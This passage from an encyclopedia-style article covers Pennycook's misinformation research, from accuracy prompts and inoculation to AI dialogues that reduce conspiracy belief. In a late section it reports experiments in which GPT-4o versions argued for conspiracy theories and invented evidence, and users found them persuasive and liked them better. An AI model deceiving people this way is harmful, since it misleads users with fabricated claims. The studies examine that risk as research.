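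They answered the other criticisms with varying success. The effect was somewhat larger for the first four headlines, but it was nearly as strong when they left those out, so it does not vanish within seconds. In the more representative samples, party made no significant difference. On Mechanical Turk, prompts still worked for Republicans, but less well. Prompts had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks, and people scrolling through a feed may be more like that third than like careful survey-takers.

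The pooled experiments all came from one group, so a joint study with the critics carries more weight. Van der Linden, who co-wrote the replication, joined Pennycook, Rand and others in an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and fix their predictions and analyses in advance. They tested whether prompts work for Republicans and conservatives. The resulting paper by Martel, Rathje and colleagues, *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and analyzed them with 70 statistical models. Prompts improved sharing discernment in all 70 models.

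The dispute has left little doubt that prompts have some effect, but it has not settled whether they keep working. Participants in the pooled experiments saw only 20 to 30 headlines, and the Twitter test followed users for a day. People who see a prompt every week may start to ignore it. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) list persistence and habituation among the questions that need more research.

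### Inoculation

Roozenbeek and van der Linden are also leading advocates of a rival method, inoculation or prebunking, which teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques before they see misinformation. The short videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* each cover a technique, such as emotional language. They open with a warning, explain how the technique works and then give a harmless, funny example. Technology companies have adopted the method on a large scale, and one Google campaign reached 21 million Germans.

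Pennycook doubted that a technique such as emotional language shows that a story is false. He told the Cornell Chronicle that some things really are disgusting and that legitimate news uses emotional language too. Someone who learns to distrust such language may reject true stories along with false ones.

He tested this in another adversarial collaboration, with researchers who included Stephan Lewandowsky, a proponent of inoculation. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 participants. The researchers used headlines based on real true and false stories and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. The inoculation video helped people spot emotional manipulation but did not improve their ability to tell true content from false. Adding accuracy reminders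 to the video did improve this ability, because people believed more of the true content.

Inoculation has also had little effect in simulated social media feeds. In most inoculation experiments, researchers ask people outright whether a post is manipulative, but people scrolling through social media get no such prompt. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (2025), Wang, Phillips and colleagues, with Pennycook as senior author, put the emotional-language video partway through a scrolling feed in four randomized experiments with 3,832 participants. The video reduced the sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the researchers had written every post in the feed to test that one technique, and even then the effect was small (0.16 standard deviations). The reduction disappeared when they used real tweets or mixed in posts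 with other kinds of manipulation.

Other researchers have tried to make inoculation last longer. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) describes follow-up treatments that help people remember the lesson. But its main measure is how manipulative people find a post, so it does not address Pennycook's objection that spotting manipulation is different from spotting falsehood.

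### Platforms and partisanship

Pennycook has long wanted platforms to test such measures openly. While he was at Regina, he told Ryder that he was open-minded about what companies should do as long as they had evidence for it, and complained that their efforts were "all behind closed doors." By late 2024 he was more worried that they were giving up. He told the Cornell Chronicle that companies had become less willing to intervene because critics describe even educational measures as censorship. He argues that prompts and inoculation are not censorship, since users still decide for themselves what is true. He also concedes that much misinformation comes from political elites, whom platforms find harder to influence.

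Pennycook says studies of what people share show far more misinformation on the right than on the left, and he told Ryder that misinformation "has gone mainstream largely because of Trump." Critics including Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman from Ohio, reply that the finding depends on who defines misinformation, and that conservatives will appear to share more falsehoods if liberals decide what is true.

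Pennycook answers with a study in which he and his colleagues asked politically balanced groups of ordinary people to judge the quality of the sources each side shares. People on the right still shared more misinformation by this standard. The 16-country study gives some reason to trust such groups, since the average of only 15 ratings per headline separated true from false more than 90% of the time in almost every country. But those headlines were clearly true or clearly false, and a balanced group can still be wrong about a disputed claim or an unfamiliar news source.

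The finding also does not mean that conservatives reason worse. In the second *Lazy, not biased* study, Clinton and Trump supporters were each better than the other side at judging headlines that suited their own politics, and the overall difference between them was tiny. Pennycook attributes the imbalance in sharing to "a variety of cultural and historical reasons," and he told Ryder that people who get their news from a "poisonous information environment" will naturally hold false beliefs. He therefore thinks interventions need some targeting, though he recognizes that this makes them harder to defend politically.

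## AI dialogues and conspiracy belief

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as a secret plot by powerful people. While at Regina, Pennycook told Ryder that people who believe such theories are notoriously resistant to changing their minds, and that he had tried without success to talk a relative out of them. His experiments with Costello and Rand changed his view of the theories and their believers, according to *Can a Chatbot Convince Conspiracy Theorists of the Truth?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Question Everything on which he was the guest.

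Pennycook's theory predicts that good counterevidence helps people correct themselves, so he had some reason to expect the result, but conspiracy believers had looked like an exception. "It's really validating to know that evidence does matter," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024). He also said the findings suggest that any belief without good evidence "could be shifted," which goes well beyond what the experiments tested.

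### The 2024 experiment

Earlier researchers who tried to correct conspiracy theories mostly gave every participant the same text. But two people who think the US government staged the September 11 attacks may have different reasons, such as the temperature at which steel weakens or how officials behaved afterward, and a fixed text may address neither. Justin Dollman, an outside analyst who set out to replicate the paper's results, considered the dialogues an important advance in method because they avoid this problem (Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*).

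Costello, Pennycook and Rand first asked Americans how strongly they believed 15 common conspiracy theories. Each participant then described in their own words a theory they found convincing, and gave their reasons and evidence. An AI model summarized this in one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of two conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In the debunking dialogue, the model responded to the person's stated reasons over three rounds. For example, it told one participant, who believed Princess Diana was killed so that Prince Charles could remarry, that Charles did not remarry until eight years after her death. The control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. Everyone then rated their original statement again, and in one of the two experiments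 the researchers asked for new ratings ten days and two months later.

Nieman Lab, which covers journalism research, reported that 2,190 conspiracy believers took part. The dialogues reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the reduction remained two months later. This figure is the average drop in how strongly participants believed, not the share who gave up the theory. With an average reduction, a person who began at 80 would end at 64, less sure but still inclined to believe it. Belief in conspiracy theories that the dialogue had not covered also fell somewhat.

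### The expression of concern

*Science* published its expression of concern in June 2026. The authors had learned that some of the exact values in the paper were hard to reproduce from the public dataset. They then found that their analysis code had not screened participants the way the paper described, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public data. They gave the journal a corrected analysis. According to Phelan, they say its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

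Costello was firmer in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. "None of the findings or conclusions will change," he said, while the journal was still evaluating the correction.

On September 29, 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to their public dataset, first posted in 2024 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected screening leaves 748 people in one experiment and 1,346 in the other. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The authors still report a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. They made this correction themselves, and *Science* does not appear to have announced a ruling as of early December 2026.

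The errors seem to affect who counts as a participant more than what happened to the participants. But outsiders can settle this better than the authors can, and the most useful outside evidence so far comes from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. He also thought journals should rerun authors' code on their data before publishing, which might have caught these problems in 2024.

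### Why the dialogues work

In November 2026, the original team reported two new experiments with 2,193 American adults in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). They tested which part of a debunking dialogue changes people's minds. People might defer to an AI model because they think it is neutral, relax in a patient and friendly conversation, or give in to the length of the replies. Pennycook's theory implies that the counterevidence changes their minds.

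The researchers removed these possible causes one at a time. They used GPT-4 in one experiment, with 1,290 participants, and GPT-5.2 in the other, with 903. The table shows the average drop in belief on the 100-point scale.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Standard debunking dialogue | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 | Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
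| GPT-4 | Model told to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| GPT-4 | Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 | Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Standard debunking dialogue | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Conversation on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

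Belief averaged 80.5 before the standard dialogue in both experiments and fell by about 14% with GPT-4 and 18% with GPT-5.2, both a little below the 20% in the 2024 paper. With GPT-5.2, most people who started above the midpoint of the scale still leaned toward their theory afterward, but 23% finished below the midpoint, compared with 1.5% of those who talked about cats and dogs, firefighters or their medical care.

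Removing the facts made by far the largest difference. The model's replies still described the theory as false, but they used analogies and stories, and often reminders of the people the events had hurt, such as the victims and first responders of September 11. They contained fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The remaining effect was 3.8 points, not much more than the 1.4-point drop in belief after an unrelated chat, though the two figures come from different experiments.

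A single tailored message lowered belief about 79% as much as the full dialogue did (10.3 points versus 13.1, relative to the unrelated chat). The range around that estimate is wide (58% to 101%), so the back-and-forth may add a fair amount or nothing. Rand had already told the *NZ Herald* in 2024 that a version of the model instructed to correct people "without the niceties" worked just as well.

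The experiments were too small to rule out modest effects. In the GPT-4 experiment, each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. Telling people that the AI was trying to change their minds may well weaken the dialogue's effect slightly, as the drop from 10.9 to 9.1 suggests, but a study of this size could easily miss that. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources, specific details and logical argument together, so the result does not show which of them people respond to. The researchers did not contact participants again, so the evidence that the change lasts still comes from the 2024 paper.

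Other research has found that facts also make AI models more persuasive about politics. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lin and others in which AI models canvassed for candidates in the Canadian national election and the Polish presidential election. The models became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from making factual claims. In a British study, also from 2025, telling a model to supply large quantities of facts and evidence was the most effective way to make it persuasive on political issues.

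Pennycook's theory implies that counterevidence should work best on people who like to think things over. In the 2024 data, the dialogue's effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to revise one's beliefs in light of evidence. However, the researchers measured this disposition about 12 days after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds may have felt more open-minded as a result. Even people who scored low on the measure changed their belief by about 12 points.

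### Doubts about the measure and the participants

All these numbers are based on self-reported beliefs. Some participants may have lowered their ratings out of politeness or because they recognized the study's purpose. If that were the main cause, the version without facts should have worked about as well, since the model's replies contradicted participants just as openly. Telling participants the AI's purpose should also have increased the effect, but it did not. Politeness may account for a few points but probably not most of the change.

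Being asked to reflect on a belief does not seem to be enough to soften it. The participants who went on to discuss cats and dogs had also written out their theory and their reasons, and their belief hardly moved. When the researchers collected the first rating before asking people to elaborate, belief still fell by 10.3 points.

The choice of participants is harder to defend. They were volunteers on a paid survey site, and the most committed believers may avoid such sites or refuse to talk to an AI model. Costello and colleagues reply that people signed up without knowing the study was about conspiracy theories, and that few left once they found out. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, about 5% of those assigned to the full dialogue dropped out after it began. Counting everyone who dropped out as unmoved left a 12.5-point difference from the control group.

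That accounts for people who quit, but not people who never join survey panels. The samples were also better educated and less religious than the American public. A "believer" in these experiments was anyone who named a conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher, which includes people with a mild suspicion as well as people who have organized their lives around a theory.

The dialogues lowered belief even among the more committed participants in the samples. Among those who said that most of their friends and family agreed with them, the GPT-5.2 dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated chat. The difference was 9.8 points for theories that people rated very important to their worldview and 14.7 for less important ones, though the gap between those figures could be due to chance. Belief fell less among people who distrusted AI than among those who trusted it, but still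 by more than 10 points.

These findings do not show that a committed believer would choose to use DebunkBot. The participants were already in a paid study when they learned what the conversation would be about, and someone at home can simply leave the conversation.

### Harder cases

Several later studies tested the method under conditions where it seemed more likely to fail. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues, with Pennycook as the last author, tested whether it matters that people are talking to an AI. In their preregistered experiment with 955 people, participants who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as those who knew it was an AI model. This makes it unlikely that people were deferring to a machine they took to be objective. It also suggests that a human with the same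 facts at hand might do as well.

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a severe test of AI dialogues because prejudice may be driving the belief, and correcting the facts would not remove it. Pennycook co-authored a study, published by the ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, in which short dialogues with an AI model still reduced belief in such theories. People who stop believing these theories may remain prejudiced against Jews.

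*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports the effect its title describes, and cites the 2024 dialogues as one reason to expect facts to help. This result is hard to reconcile with the identity-protective view, under which election denial might also seem stubborn because believing in a stolen election serves partisan loyalty.

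A commentary that *Science* published with the 2024 paper named new conspiracy theories as a possible limitation, according to the *NZ Herald*, because a model may have little information about very recent events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) examined this problem after the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In the days after the July 2024 attempt on Trump, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman or his motives. Short dialogues still reduced belief in the theories that were forming, and there were signs that the effect carried over to how people judged related events later.

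This result fits less well with the idea that decisive facts are what persuade people, because few such facts existed yet. The model could still point out that a claim had no support, or that an ordinary explanation was available. In *Just the Facts*, too, GPT-5.2 often argued about what would count as evidence, for instance that a true claim should leave records that others can check.

### Models that argue for conspiracy theories

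If people respond to facts, they may also respond to claims that only look factual. Costello and colleagues, in the nine-author paper with Pennycook and Rand, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They asked each person to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model instructed to argue for or against it. Starting with undecided people made the two directions comparable, because people near the middle of the scale can move either way.

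With a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version complied just as readily, and moved belief up by 11.9 points and down by 12.9. The size of the increase did not differ significantly from the size of the decrease for either version. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after the standard model supplied invented evidence.

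People also liked the misleading model better. In the experiment without safeguards, they rated its arguments as stronger, its information as newer to them and its manner as more collaborative, and they trusted AI slightly more afterward than people who had heard the case against the conspiracy theory. This may be partly because the model agreed with something they already half believed.

These results make the debunking experiments less encouraging. Participants in both kinds of study gave weight to apparent evidence, as Pennycook's theory predicts for people who are willing to think. But they could not check a stream of confident claims as they read, and being willing to think does little to protect people from a source that invents its evidence.

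Debunking did have some advantages. When the model argued against a theory, 16% of participants changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. Debunking also greatly improved the practice social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing for the theories had little effect on them. The harm was also reversible. After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the model had deceived them and had it correct its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, belief then fell to 5.8 points below its starting level, and the participant who had reached 99% ended at 10%. Outside a laboratory, people deceived by a chatbot may never receive a correction.

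The researchers then added an instruction to the standard model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments." With it, the model raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for a conspiracy theory, but lowered belief by about as much as before, 11.0 points, when arguing against one. A second AI system checked the claims and rated 5.9% of those supporting the theories as false, down from 22.8% without the instruction. Belief still rose a little, perhaps because a one-sided selection of true statements can also mislead.

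GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Developers can evidently build a model that refuses, but this protects only the people who use that model. Costello and colleagues describe the truth instruction as a proof of concept and do not expect it to stop a determined person who controls the model's instructions.

Pennycook's coauthor Costello told Bittel that the debunking results give "cause for optimism" about people's willingness to update their beliefs when they hear good arguments. Pennycook made similar remarks to the Los Angeles Times in 2024, before the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories. In the later paper, all nine authors warn that people are no less susceptible to AI that misleads than to AI that informs, and that any advantage for the truth will have to come partly from how companies design their models.
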